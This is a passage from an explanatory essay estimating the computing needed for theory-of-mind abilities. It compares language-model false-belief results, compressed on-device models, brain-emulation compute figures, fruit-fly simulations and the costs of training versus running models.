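Memorising the Sally-Anne story would not help with a computer program, so this model has learned something more general, a way of detecting that a record is out of date. It may have no machinery specific to minds, although the researchers do not rule such machinery out. A general mechanism can be enough to predict where Alice will look. The group that signalled a mismatch in the steering experiments had only 22 attention heads, about 1% of the total, but those heads depend on the rest of the model to process the story, much as a wasp's face recognition depends on the rest of its visual system.

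This does not explain why models fail when stories become less regular. Sahin and colleagues used only three story templates, and they cite an earlier test in which GPT-4o got 9% of stories right and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model got none. A program had searched for stories that are difficult for models, so these low scores are weak evidence about typical cases. But they show that a general mechanism in a fairly large model can still break down.

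### Does it help to reason first?

Many models released since late 2024 write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn gave several of these models the Sally-Anne task, stories about lies and sarcasm, and new tasks based on Ullman's alterations. GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini all got full marks on the first-order Sally-Anne task, and only Grok-3-mini made a mistake on the second-order one. Claude did equally well with its reasoning turned off, so these tasks are now too easy to show any benefit from reasoning.

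The altered tasks had 14 questions, each worth up to one point. Claude scored 10 with reasoning and 7 without. In one question, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and labels it "nike shoes". Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, and corrected itself only when the researchers asked why.

Nearly every model failed on two of the alterations. In one, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and answered that Adu will look on the chest. The researchers marked this wrong, presumably because Adu would see the flower as soon as he walked in. They suggest that the change is obvious only to someone who pictures the room. The test had only 14 questions, so the exact scores mean little, but the failures were consistent.

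De Haan and colleagues think that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already find, rather than giving them a new kind of social understanding. If so, longer reasoning can make up for only part of what a small model lacks. Writing 1,000 tokens of reasoning also takes a 13-billion-parameter model 26 trillion FLOP, ten times as much as reading the story. On an RTX 4090, the answer would take at least 13 seconds, which is fine for planning a meeting but too slow for a conversation.

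Games test whether a model can use what it infers about an opponent, which stories cannot show. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 251 people in two games. In the inspection game, the player is an employee who chooses each round whether to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer was a program that used second-order beliefs. The researchers also told some models to predict the employer's choice before making their own.

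| Model | Average payoff per round | With a prediction first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | Not tested |

GPT-5, which reasons without being told to, and GPT-4.1 with predictions did about as well as people. The others did worse. A prediction takes only a few extra tokens, so it improves a model's performance with little extra computing. This result also supports the point in *Mind Your Theory* that deciding to consider what others think is a separate step from working out what they think.

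However, the predictions were often poor. DeepSeek's were no better than chance, and Gemini's were wrong more often than right, yet both models earned much more. Players who changed their choice more often also tended to earn more, so some of the gain may have come from being harder to predict. GPT-5 gives the best evidence of real adaptation. In rock-paper-scissors, it adjusted its depth of reasoning to opponents of zero, first and second order, and did better than people. OpenAI has not published GPT-5's size, so this result can't show how small a model could do the same.

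### What do broader tests find?

False belief is only one part of understanding other people. In *CogToM*, Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) assembled 8,513 items covering 46 kinds of task, from white lies to hidden emotions, and gave them to 22 models. The researchers asked each four-option question five times, with the options in different orders, so that a preference for one letter would not affect the scores.

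Llama 2 models from 2023, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, scored between 45% and 55%. The best models of late 2025 passed 80%. Within a family, larger models did better, but Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters beat both the older 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and the even larger Mixtral, so the number of parameters needed for a given score depends on when developers trained the model. When Tong and colleagues averaged the models' accuracy on each question, the results for the older kinds of task clustered between 90% and 100%, so those tests are becoming too easy to distinguish the best models from one another.

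The models did best on emotions, desires and figurative speech, and worst on perception. On questions about what another person could see from a different position, the median score was about 20%, below chance. The models in de Haan and colleagues' study failed in a similar way with the flower. *Understanding Large Language Models* also describes research that attributes many errors on altered false-belief tasks to a poor grasp of the physical world rather than a failure to represent beliefs.

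This weakness matters more for a robot than for a chatbot. Level 3, knowledge tracking, starts with working out what another agent can see, and a language model does this unreliably from a description alone. A separate program could supply this information by computing lines of sight from a map of the room, which takes a few thousand operations. Combining the two would probably take less computing power than using a language model large enough to infer the same thing from text, but only when a map is available.

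### Models that fit on a phone or one graphics card

By late 2026, a phone could hold a model with twice as many parameters as the best one in Trott and colleagues' comparison. PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026) describes a compressed version of Qwen3.6 27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. The original takes up 54 GB at 16 bits per parameter. A common 4-bit version takes up 18 GB, which fits on an RTX 4090 but not on a phone.

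PrismML reduced each parameter to either −1 or +1 and stored a scaling number for each group of parameters. The resulting model averages 1.125 bits per parameter and takes up 3.9 GB, small enough for an iPhone 17 Pro. A second version, which also allows the value 0, takes up 5.9 GB, preserves more of the original model's quality and runs on an ordinary laptop.

Compression reduces memory and bandwidth much more than arithmetic. The phone version still has 27 billion parameters, so each token takes about 54 billion operations, although multiplying by −1 or +1 is simpler than ordinary multiplication. To write ten tokens a second, the phone has to fetch 39 GB per second from memory, compared with 540 GB per second for the 16-bit original.

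Models designed to be small are improving too. *Inkling-2-Mini Local AI Model Benchmark* (Ganglani, 2026) examines claims that the 5.4 GB model Inkling-2-Mini beats Qwen 3.8 27B at coding and reasoning. Artificial Analysis' *Consumer Inference Systems* compares 39 models that fit within 8 GB along with the working memory for a text of about 8,000 tokens. It measures their speed on an iPhone 17 Pro and a Galaxy S26 Ultra, and averages their scores on five tests of skills such as using tools, following instructions, recalling facts and solving math problems.

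None of those five tests measures social reasoning, and skill at mathematics or coding is a poor guide to it. The 7-billion-parameter model that Sarangi and Salam trained could already reason step by step but failed to apply what it had learned about beliefs to a new format. Heavy compression might also preserve a model's general fluency while removing the less common knowledge that unfamiliar social situations require.

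Trott and colleagues' 192 passages would be a first check that requires little computation. They total roughly 19,000 tokens, so a 27-billion-parameter model would need about 10¹⁵ FLOP to read them all, which would take 17 minutes on a processor that sustained a trillion FLOP/s. The test should include the versions that ask about Marta, and some in which David can see the wine from the door, to guard against a model passing by matching word patterns.

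## How much computing would it take to run a brain?

A program that treats every neuron as a simple unit would need roughly a billion FLOP/s to run a fruit fly's brain, which a Raspberry Pi can provide. For the human brain, a detailed estimate from 2020 ranges from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, equivalent to between about an eighth of an RTX 4090 graphics card and about 1,200 of them. Brains are useful evidence of how much computing is enough, because a computer that could do everything a fly's or a person's brain does could also work out whatever the fly or person can about others.

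### Synapses times spikes times FLOP

Neurons signal to one another with spikes, which are brief electrical pulses. A spike that reaches a synapse raises or lowers the voltage of the neuron on the other side, by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. The standard estimate counts these events and assigns each one a cost in arithmetic:

FLOP/s = number of synapses × spikes per synapse per second × FLOP per spike

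Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and worked through each term in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* He assumes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. Many earlier estimates assumed far higher rates, often about 100 spikes per second, which some neurons can reach. But by one calculation, an average of 1.8 spikes per neuron per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. Recordings may also favour active neurons, which would make average firing rates look higher than they are.

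Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP per spike. The lower figure is a single addition, which is enough if a spike only adds the strength of the synapse to the receiving neuron's voltage. In a real neuron, the effect of a spike also changes over some milliseconds, and calculating that change takes 40 FLOP by one estimate. The upper figure covers this and leaves some room for processes nobody yet understands.

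The table uses the same spike rates and costs for all three brains.

| Brain | Synapses | Low estimate (0.1 spikes per second, 1 FLOP each) | High estimate (1 spike per second, 100 FLOP each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 50 million | 5 million FLOP/s | 5 billion FLOP/s |
| Honeybee | 1 billion | 100 million FLOP/s | 100 billion FLOP/s |
| Human | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 10¹³ FLOP/s | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |

Of the machines Cogliati listed, a Raspberry Pi is fast enough for the top of the fly's range and Watson for the top of the honeybee's, but even the fastest falls short of the top of the human range. The insect figures are less certain because the spike rates come from mammals. *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (2018) assumed 1,000 synapses per neuron and 10 spikes per second, which gave 10⁹ FLOP/s for the fly and 10¹⁰ for the honeybee, both within the ranges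 in the table.

The formula leaves out the work a program does between spikes. Most simulations update every neuron's voltage at regular steps to see whether it should fire. For the simplest common type of model neuron, this takes 5 to 13 FLOP per millisecond, or 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s. A fly's 140,000 neurons would need 0.7 to 1.8 billion FLOP/s. At one spike per second and one FLOP per spike, its synapses would need only 50 million FLOP/s, so updating the neurons would take most of the computing. In a human brain, which has far more synapses per neuron, the two amounts of computing are closer. Updating 86 billion simple neurons would take 4 × 10¹⁴ to 1.1 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

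Simulating neurons more realistically takes much more arithmetic. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations, a classic description of how electrical currents flow through a neuron's membrane, take about 1.2 million FLOP/s per neuron, or 170 billion for the fly. Dividing each neuron into a thousand pieces and simulating each piece separately would raise that to 1.7 × 10¹⁴, twice what an RTX 4090 can do. The 2018 proposal gives a higher estimate of 1.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a biologically realistic fly.

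Estimates for the human brain vary even more with the level of detail. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* cites a range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s from a 2008 study, and attributes the uncertainty mainly to the open question of how much biological detail a faithful copy needs. Better computers can't answer that question, because researchers have to build simulations and see which ones behave like the animal.

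### What have the fly simulations shown?

The best test so far is a model of the fruit fly (*Drosophila*) brain that Shiu and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. They built it from a wiring map of more than 125,000 neurons in an adult fly's brain. Incoming spikes push a neuron's voltage up or down, the voltage leaks away, and the neuron fires if its voltage reaches a threshold. The map determines which neurons each spike reaches, and the chemical that the firing neuron probably releases determines whether the spike excites or inhibits them.

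When the researchers switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons respond to taste and which ones a fly needs to start feeding. It also predicted which neurons would make the neurons that control the feeding muscles fire, and the team confirmed this by activating neurons in real flies with light. The model also did well on the circuit for cleaning the antennae. Wiring and very simple neurons are therefore enough to explain some of a fly's behaviour, and such a model needs about the least computation per neuron of any that produces spikes.

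In March 2026, the start-up Eon Systems connected this brain model to a simulated body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claim and noted that Eon had released the code for the brain but not for its connection to the body. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the work more cautiously, as a first step that combines existing models. The simulation repeats four steps:

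1. Events in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activate the matching sensory neurons.
2. The brain model calculates its response over 15 milliseconds.
3. The activity of a few output neurons becomes a simple command, such as to turn, walk forward or eat.
4. The body carries out the command for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses next.

In Eon's demonstration, the fly followed taste cues towards food, stopped to clean virtual dust off itself, walked on and began to eat.

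Much of this behaviour did not come from the simulated brain. Separate programs, trained to imitate real flies, moved the legs. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, but Eon used only a handful and chose manually how strongly each would affect the body. The model also had a visual system, but what the fly saw had little influence on what it did. Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger were largely missing.

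Eon reported no social behaviour. In the brain model, neurons that detect an approaching object activate neurons that trigger escape, but Eon had not yet connected this response to the body. The virtual fly therefore could not dodge a hand, which is the everyday example of level 1. Courtship would be even harder to simulate, because a real fly's response to the same stimulus depends on whether it has mated, how aroused it is and what it has learned. The simulation is good evidence of how much computing the feeding and grooming circuits need, but it provides little evidence of how much social behaviour would need.

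Eon did not report what computer it used or how long each simulated second took. Other researchers have compared hardware for the brain model alone. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) ran it on Intel's Loihi 2, an experimental chip that computes only when spikes arrive. When few neurons were firing, Loihi 2 was over 100 times faster than the reference version, which used Brian 2, a standard program for simulating neurons. The Brian 2 version took about the same time however many neurons were firing, as one would expect if it spent most of that time updating neurons between spikes. *FPGAFly* (2026) fitted a larger map of 166,700 fly neurons, modelled at this level of detail, onto a single FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after it is made.

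Having enough hardware doesn't guarantee a working copy of a brain. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and scientists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Even simulating those neurons with the Hodgkin-Huxley equations would take only 360 million FLOP/s, and a Raspberry Pi could supply 37 times that. But as of Carlsmith's report, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. Scientists didn't know enough about how the worm's neurons work, because a wiring map doesn't show how strongly each connection acts or how it changes.

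According to The Decoder, Eon hopes to emulate a mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons, within two years. Updating that many simple neurons would take at most 0.9 trillion FLOP/s, about 1% of what an RTX 4090 can do. Memory would be a bigger problem. If mouse neurons have 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, as human neurons do, storing one byte per synapse would take 70 to 700 GB, but the card has only 24 GB.

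### From 10¹⁷ down to 10¹⁴ for a human brain

Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the human brain on any task, given the right software. He sees less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. He stresses that the evidence is weak and that neuroscientists do not agree with one another.

He checked the synapse-counting estimate against other methods. One starts with the computing needed to do the job of one part of the brain, where a computer can already do that job, and scales up to the whole brain. In 1988, Moravec estimated that the retina does the equivalent of a billion calculations per second, which led him to 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. But the retina may not be typical of the brain, and recent neural networks that imitate its cells more closely suggest much higher numbers. Another method, which Aguirre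 also used, divides the brain's 20 watts by the Landauer limit. It gives a ceiling of about 10²² operations per second, which is too high to help determine whether running a brain would take a gaming PC or a data centre.

*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* starts from Carlsmith's figures and lowers them. Byrnes prefers 10¹⁴ synapses to 10¹⁵, because the larger number seems to be based on the assumption that all neurons have as many synapses as the large ones in the cortex. He also thinks 0.1 spikes per second is a better guess than 1. Together these changes give 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ spikes through synapses per second.

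Byrnes then allows one FLOP per spike, the bottom of Carlsmith's range. He cites a theory that the branches of a neuron in the cortex mostly compute simple combinations of "and" and "or", which would need even less. He suspects that the branches also do other things, so this evidence is only suggestive.

Byrnes's main argument for a low figure is an analogy with a pocket calculator. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly in a few steps. It could also simulate every transistor in a calculator chip as the chip multiplied them, but that would take thousands of times as much work for the same answer. Byrnes thinks simulating neurons is similarly wasteful. Programmers who understood what the neurons were computing could write a program that did it directly, and he guesses this would save a factor of about 100, though he admits he gives no justification for that number.

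In December 2025 he added an example from video games. The Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. An emulator (a program that imitates another machine) that copied it perfectly could strain a 3-gigahertz PC, a thousand times faster. Yet in the 1990s, 25-megahertz PCs ran the same games well enough, with small errors and special fixes for some titles. Going by clock speed, the less faithful copy needed about 1/120 as much computing. A program that simulated individual transistors could not run even the 1972 game *Pong* at full speed.

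The weakness of both comparisons is that people designed the calculator and the console. The programmers who wrote the 25-megahertz emulators knew what the console's chips were supposed to do, so they could judge which details to leave out. Nobody knows that about the cortex. Carlsmith describes a 2017 experiment in which two scientists applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502, a close relative of the Commodore 64's processor. They could observe and change anything in the chip, but the methods did not reveal how it processed information. Byrnes is probably right that direct programs need much less computing than simulations, but writing one requires knowing what to program.

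Byrnes uses 10¹⁴ FLOP/s as an upper limit and treats the hundredfold saving as a safety margin. But simulating 86 billion simple neurons in one-millisecond steps would take at least four times his limit, so his figure depends on a program that leaves out most of the brain's biology. With such a program, he expects an RTX 4090, which can do 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, to be roughly fast enough.

His 75% odds for a 2023 gaming PC assume this card and human speed. He gives an 85% chance that a high-end gaming PC from 2033 could run human-level AGI at a fifth of human speed or faster. The target is again an AI that matches von Neumann at science, after three years of improvements. His odds are therefore about what the hardware could eventually do, even if nobody knows how to write the program today.

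### How much memory does a brain use?

Arithmetic is of little use if the processor spends most of its time waiting for data. Byrnes argues that this would not be a problem, because he thinks an adult brain stores only about 10 GB of information. He reasons as follows:

1. At least a tenth of the cortex mainly stores things that a language model also knows, such as grammar, vocabulary and facts about celebrities.
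2. GPT-3 would probably fit in 100 GB after compression, and he guesses that it knows about 100 times as much of this material as any person.
3. That tenth of the cortex therefore stores about 1 GB, and the whole cortex about 10 GB.

As a check, Byrnes notes that a person who permanently stored 100 bits every second would accumulate 10 GB in 25 years, which seems to him too much, if anything. Ten gigabytes is about a thousandth of a bit per synapse. He suggests that the brain has so many synapses because they calculate as well as store information, so a single fact used in 1,000 calculations may need 1,000 synapses.

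An RTX 4090 has a bandwidth of 1,000 GB per second, so it could read all 10 GB a hundred times a second, but Byrnes doubts that it would need to. Someone looking at a painting might not think of a drawing from school until a friend mentions it, in which case their brain was evidently not searching everything they knew. Most of what people know seems to stay inactive until something prompts it.

In 2024 Byrnes raised his estimate to 100 GB or less after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes calculated that the plain text would take about 3 GB if well compressed, but Peek might have stored much more than the text. Byrnes says the change makes little difference to his odds. This is reasonable for bandwidth, because the card could still read all 100 GB ten times a second. But 100 GB does not fit in the card's 24 GB of memory,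 so one card would be enough only if most of the knowledge could be kept in the PC's slower main memory. That would work if he is right that most knowledge is inactive at any moment.

Jacob Cannell, who has written about both brains and AI hardware, replied that the amount of information is the wrong measure. He accepts the estimate of 10¹⁴ spikes through synapses per second. But a graphics card reaches its advertised speed only when it multiplies large, full tables of numbers, and most pairs of neurons in the brain aren't connected. A full table of the brain's connections would be mostly zeros, and processing it at the brain's speed would take about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

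The card could instead look up only the synapses it needs. It would then have to fetch about one byte for each spike, or 10¹⁴ bytes per second. An RTX 4090 can fetch only about 10¹², so Cannell concludes that running one model with 10¹⁴ synapses would take about 100 cards.

Even that number covers only fetching the data, which also has to be stored. At one byte each, 10¹⁴ synapses take up 100 terabytes, which would fill nearly 4,200 cards. Programmers can sometimes save memory by doing more arithmetic. According to Carlsmith, the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich lacked the 10,000 terabytes he needed to store the synapse strengths for a large brain simulation he ran, so his program worked out the wiring again at every step. This works only when a rule generates the wiring, so it can't reproduce wiring that holds a lifetime of memories.

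Byrnes argues that an AI does not need to copy the brain's synapses. If the brain uses 100 trillion of them to store 100 billion bits, a better-designed program could store the same information compactly. Cannell objects that compact storage slows down retrieval. For example, a small neural network can store a three-dimensional scene, but it has to use all its parameters to work out a single point. With a larger, less compressed data structure, a program can look up the point in a few steps. On this view, the brain can think with so little arithmetic because it has so many synapses, and compressing them would make each thought require more arithmetic.

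Byrnes tested this idea by comparing the brain with GPT-3. He guessed that a thought takes about 0.3 seconds. In that time, the tenth of the cortex that deals with language would do 3 × 10¹² FLOP, while he estimated that a comparable step in GPT-3 takes about 3 × 10¹¹. If synapses saved arithmetic, the brain should have needed fewer FLOP than GPT-3. Cannell put GPT-3's figure nearer 8 × 10¹¹ and the brain's at 3 × 10¹¹ to 3 × 10¹², so he saw no clear difference. The comparison is too rough to settle the question, since nobody knows how much of a thought one step of GPT-3 corresponds to.

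Cannell's figure is the better guide for running a copy of a human brain, while Byrnes's would apply to a program that does the same jobs by different methods. The 27-billion-parameter language model that PrismML compressed to 3.9 GB gives Byrnes some support, because it holds a great deal of general knowledge. However, another commenter pointed out that Byrnes's argument assumes what it needs to prove, that a 2022 language model already stored everything human language ability requires, and the amount required is the hardest part of the question.

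### How could one gaming PC turn out to be too little?

Byrnes lists several ways in which he could be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more. He considers the first the most likely and the others progressively less so:

- Researchers could fail to discover a principle that saves the brain a great deal of computation, and make up for it with larger machines.
- Something could matter that nobody, or at least not Byrnes, has thought of.
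- His argument about memory could be confused, so that an AGI would need 10 to 100 terabytes after all.
- People could settle on an unnecessarily complicated algorithm in which a small part does all the useful work. He thinks someone would notice this within three years.

He also lists Cannell's objections, which led him to lower his odds slightly.

His estimate had changed little by June 2025, when he wrote in *Foom & Doom 1* that he expected human-level AGI to need something like one consumer graphics card. He argues that human intelligence relies on a fairly simple method that language models lack. His evidence is that the cortex repeats much the same structure throughout, that the instructions for building the brain fit in a small genome, and that people with the same brain design learned both to farm and to build rockets. If he is right, we can infer little from the size of today's data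 centres about how much hardware intelligence needs, because the programs they run lack this method.

In a reply, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed that such a method might exist but expected it to appear first on a very large cluster of computers. He thought early versions would be less efficient than the brain, perhaps by a factor of a thousand, and that closing the gap would take time. He was mainly discussing the computing needed to train an AI. If running one were equally inefficient, Byrnes's 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would become 10¹⁷, close to the Metaculus forecast for human-level AGI. Byrnes expects early versions to do nothing impressive until little work remains to complete them. Both could be right about the hardware, since Greenblatt is describing the first working system and Byrnes is describing one that people have had years to improve.

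Another commenter, like Cannell, argued that moving data is the real limit, and estimated that one brain would need 5,000 graphics cards. The commenter got that number from a chatbot and had not checked it, so it adds little to Cannell's calculation.

### Why a whole brain is an upper limit for social awareness

Carlsmith compares his method to planning a bridge by counting the bricks in an old one. That many bricks is enough to cross the river, but a better design might use far fewer. Similarly, if a computer can do everything a brain does with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, that is enough for any one of the brain's abilities, but the minimum could be much lower.

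Social awareness alone probably takes much less computing than running a whole brain, because a brain also has to see, smell, balance and move its body. A paper wasp, for example, has about as many neurons as a honeybee, and running its whole brain would take about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s under the 2018 proposal's assumptions. The earlier estimate for the small network that could tell 30 nestmates apart was 430,000 FLOP/s, about 23,000 times less. The true difference would be smaller, because that network relied on something else to find the face.

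A simulation raises the limit further, because most of its arithmetic goes into reproducing how neurons work rather than what they achieve. Merritt and colleagues' best two-neuron agents used about 4,000 FLOP/s to find a partner. Simulating an agent's two neurons with the more realistic Hodgkin-Huxley equations would have taken 2.4 million FLOP/s without making the agent any better at the task.

The limit holds only if the simulation includes everything that matters, and the fly model leaves out learning, which a wasp needs to remember a rival. Carlsmith's range includes an allowance for learning, but nobody has tested it on a working human-scale model.

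The human figure may also be closer to the minimum for social reasoning than for some other abilities. Christiano told Carlsmith that he expects the brain to be close to maximally efficient at some tasks that use most of its resources. He did not say which tasks, but he has elsewhere named social reasoning as something human brains evolved to do well. This matters for a program that has to follow a negotiation as well as a person does, but not for one that only has to notice who has seen the marble.

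## Does learning these abilities take more hardware than using them?

Learning a broad ability takes far more hardware than using it, but learning a narrow one may not take much. OLMo 2 13B, the best of the 41 language models that Trott and colleagues tested on false-belief stories, runs on one RTX 4090 graphics card, but training it on that card would take about 175 years. In a few minutes, a Raspberry Pi could evolve the agents that find each other by sound. A table of who last saw what needs no training, because a programmer can write its rules by hand.

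### Evolving a controller

Froese and colleagues did not publish the total arithmetic behind their one-neuron agents, but they gave enough detail for an estimate. Evolution ran for up to about 1,000 generations of 100 candidate networks, each tested in ten trials of 3,000 simulation steps. At every step, the program evaluated two three-neuron networks four times each, moved the two bodies and worked out how loud each agent sounded to the other. If this took about 1,000 operations, the total is:

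100 candidates × 1,000 generations × 10 trials × 3,000 steps × 1,000 FLOP = 3 × 10¹² FLOP

A Raspberry Pi could run the evolution in under four minutes. A Commodore 64 would take about four years, though the whole population would fit in its memory. These times are probably overestimates, because evolution usually succeeded well before the thousandth generation.

Failed searches can add much more computation. In the perceptual crossing task, only three of Merritt and colleagues' 100 runs with two neurons succeeded. If searches for the sound task failed as often, a success would take about 33 runs on average, or 10¹⁴ FLOP, which would still take only two hours on a Raspberry Pi.

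Evolution takes so little computing power here only because the simulated world is so simple. The full search includes a million trials, which would take almost two years with real robots at one minute per trial, however fast the computer was.

### Training a language model

Besides the 2 FLOP per parameter that it takes to predict each token, training needs about 4 more to work backwards through the network and find how each parameter contributed to the error. This gives the usual rule:

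training FLOP = 6 × parameters × training tokens

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) reports that OLMo 2 13B trained on 5.6 trillion tokens. The first 5 trillion were mostly web pages. The other 600 billion came from a smaller, better selection, which the team used in four separate runs before averaging the resulting parameters. The rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token gives 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP for 13 billion parameters. The team's figure is 4.6 × 10²³, which implies about 13.7 billion parameters.

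Training this model on an RTX 4090 would take 175 years even at the card's full speed of 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, which real training doesn't reach. The card also has too little memory. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because the program has to store corrections and running averages as well as the parameters. For this model, that is about 220 GB, nine times what the card holds.

Learning a narrow skill takes much less computing power. Wang and Wang trained their networks on at least a million Sally-Anne stories. If each story had about 100 tokens, training the 80-million-parameter network once through a million stories would take 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The graphics card could do that in ten minutes, and a Raspberry Pi in about six weeks.

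Parameter count alone is a poor predictor of how much compute training takes. The table combines Walsh and colleagues' figure with others from *ÜberWeb* (2026), a study of training data that lists the training compute for several small models.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training FLOP | Time on one RTX 4090 at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 billion | 9 trillion | 5.4 × 10²² | 21 years |
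| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 3.7 × 10²³ | 140 years |
| OLMo 2 13B | 13.7 billion | 5.6 trillion | 4.6 × 10²³ | 175 years |
| Qwen3 8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 650 years |

Qwen3 1.7B has an eighth as many parameters as OLMo 2 13B, but training it took 80% as much arithmetic because it was trained on more text. Extra training text can partly make up for a model's small size. The developer does the extra training once, and everyone who runs the model afterwards needs less hardware than they would for a larger model.

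### A human childhood

People seem to learn with much less computing. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes estimates that raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much computing as one year of the adult's work, assuming that a brain does about the same amount of computing every year. At his figure of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, 20 years come to 6 × 10²² FLOP, about a seventh of the computing used to train OLMo 2 13B. A four-year-old, who is about old enough to pass the Sally-Anne task, has used 1.3 × 10²² FLOP on everything, including walking and talking.

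Byrnes contrasts his ratio with one from Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky argues that whoever trains the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for a year each. Drawing on a forecasting report by Ajeya Cotra, he assumed that training takes 10³⁰ FLOP and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. Karnofsky was describing a hypothetical system, and nobody has measured this ratio in a real one.

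In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, similarly expects that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. If training took three months, a million copies at ten times human speed could do 2.5 million years of human work in another three months.

The table compares these ratios with estimates for the smaller systems, assuming that each language model reads or writes ten tokens a second.

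| What learns | FLOP to learn | Years of use for the same FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| One-neuron agent | 3 × 10¹² | 50 |
| 80-million-parameter network, Sally-Anne stories only | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 1 |
| Person aged 20, at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 6 × 10²² | 20 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 4.6 × 10²³ | 53,000 |
| Karnofsky's human-level AI | 10³⁰ | 300 million |

### Why do people need so little training?

Much of the difference between 20 and several hundred million comes from Karnofsky's assumptions, since the ratio for OLMo 2 13B is more than 5,000 times lower than his. But the OLMo ratio is still thousands of times higher than the human ratio, and nobody has a fully convincing explanation for that.

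Carl Shulman, a researcher whose argument Byrnes describes, thinks people die before they can finish learning. Larger language models need more text to make the best use of a given amount of computing, and a common rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses should take in 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens, which would take 6 million years at ten tokens a second. Byrnes thinks this is partly right but doubts that it is most of the explanation. He thinks the brain's memory is far too small for that calculation. People's skills also tend to level off, whereas someone who had done only a tiny part of their training should keep improving. And a rule measured on language models may not apply to a brain, which learns differently.

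Jacob Cannell, who also disputed Byrnes's estimate of memory, argues that the brain uses a very large network to learn from very little data. He estimates that the language areas of the cortex do 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP of learning, compared with 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3, which saw almost a thousand times as much text. A larger network needs more arithmetic for each example but can learn more from it, which would explain why children need so few sentences. This explanation assumes that the brain and GPT-3 learn in similar ways, which Byrnes doubts. Cannell also thinks training an AGI would take about 1,000 graphics cards because of the memory it would need.

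Another possibility is that a newborn's brain already contains a learning method that evolution refined over millions of lifetimes. Counting only the 20 years would then leave out most of the computation. Byrnes mostly rejects this too. He thinks a small team of programmers could find the necessary settings by trial and error, but nobody has done so for human-level learning.

If training took only 20 times as much computing as a year of use, and a gaming PC could run a human-level AI, then ordinary hardware could train one too. Byrnes doubts this matters much in practice, because he expects that someone would eventually leak the parameters of a finished AI, and adapting it would take far less computing than training a new one.

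Copying also makes a high ratio less of a problem for machines than for people, because each person has to learn individually, while a developer only has to train a model once. If a million people used OLMo 2 13B, each one's share of the training would be about an hour and a half of computing on an RTX 4090.

### Small models that learn from large ones

Some small models depend on large ones because they are trained by distillation, in which a small "student" network learns from the outputs of a large "teacher". In ordinary training, the text provides one right answer at each point, such as "garage" after "David thinks the wine is in the". A teacher gives a probability for every word, perhaps 70% for "garage", 20% for "fridge" and 5% for "cellar". The student adjusts its parameters to match these probabilities, so it also learns which other words were plausible. Developers can also train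 the student on text the teacher has written.

Distilling a large model into a small one often gives better results than training the small one from scratch. In a 2024 addition to his post, Byrnes suggested that a learner needs room to keep track of a huge number of ideas about the world, nearly all of which turn out to be wrong. Once training has shown which ideas are useful, a much smaller model can store them. If he is right, learning an ability takes more memory than using it, even if the learner has unlimited time.

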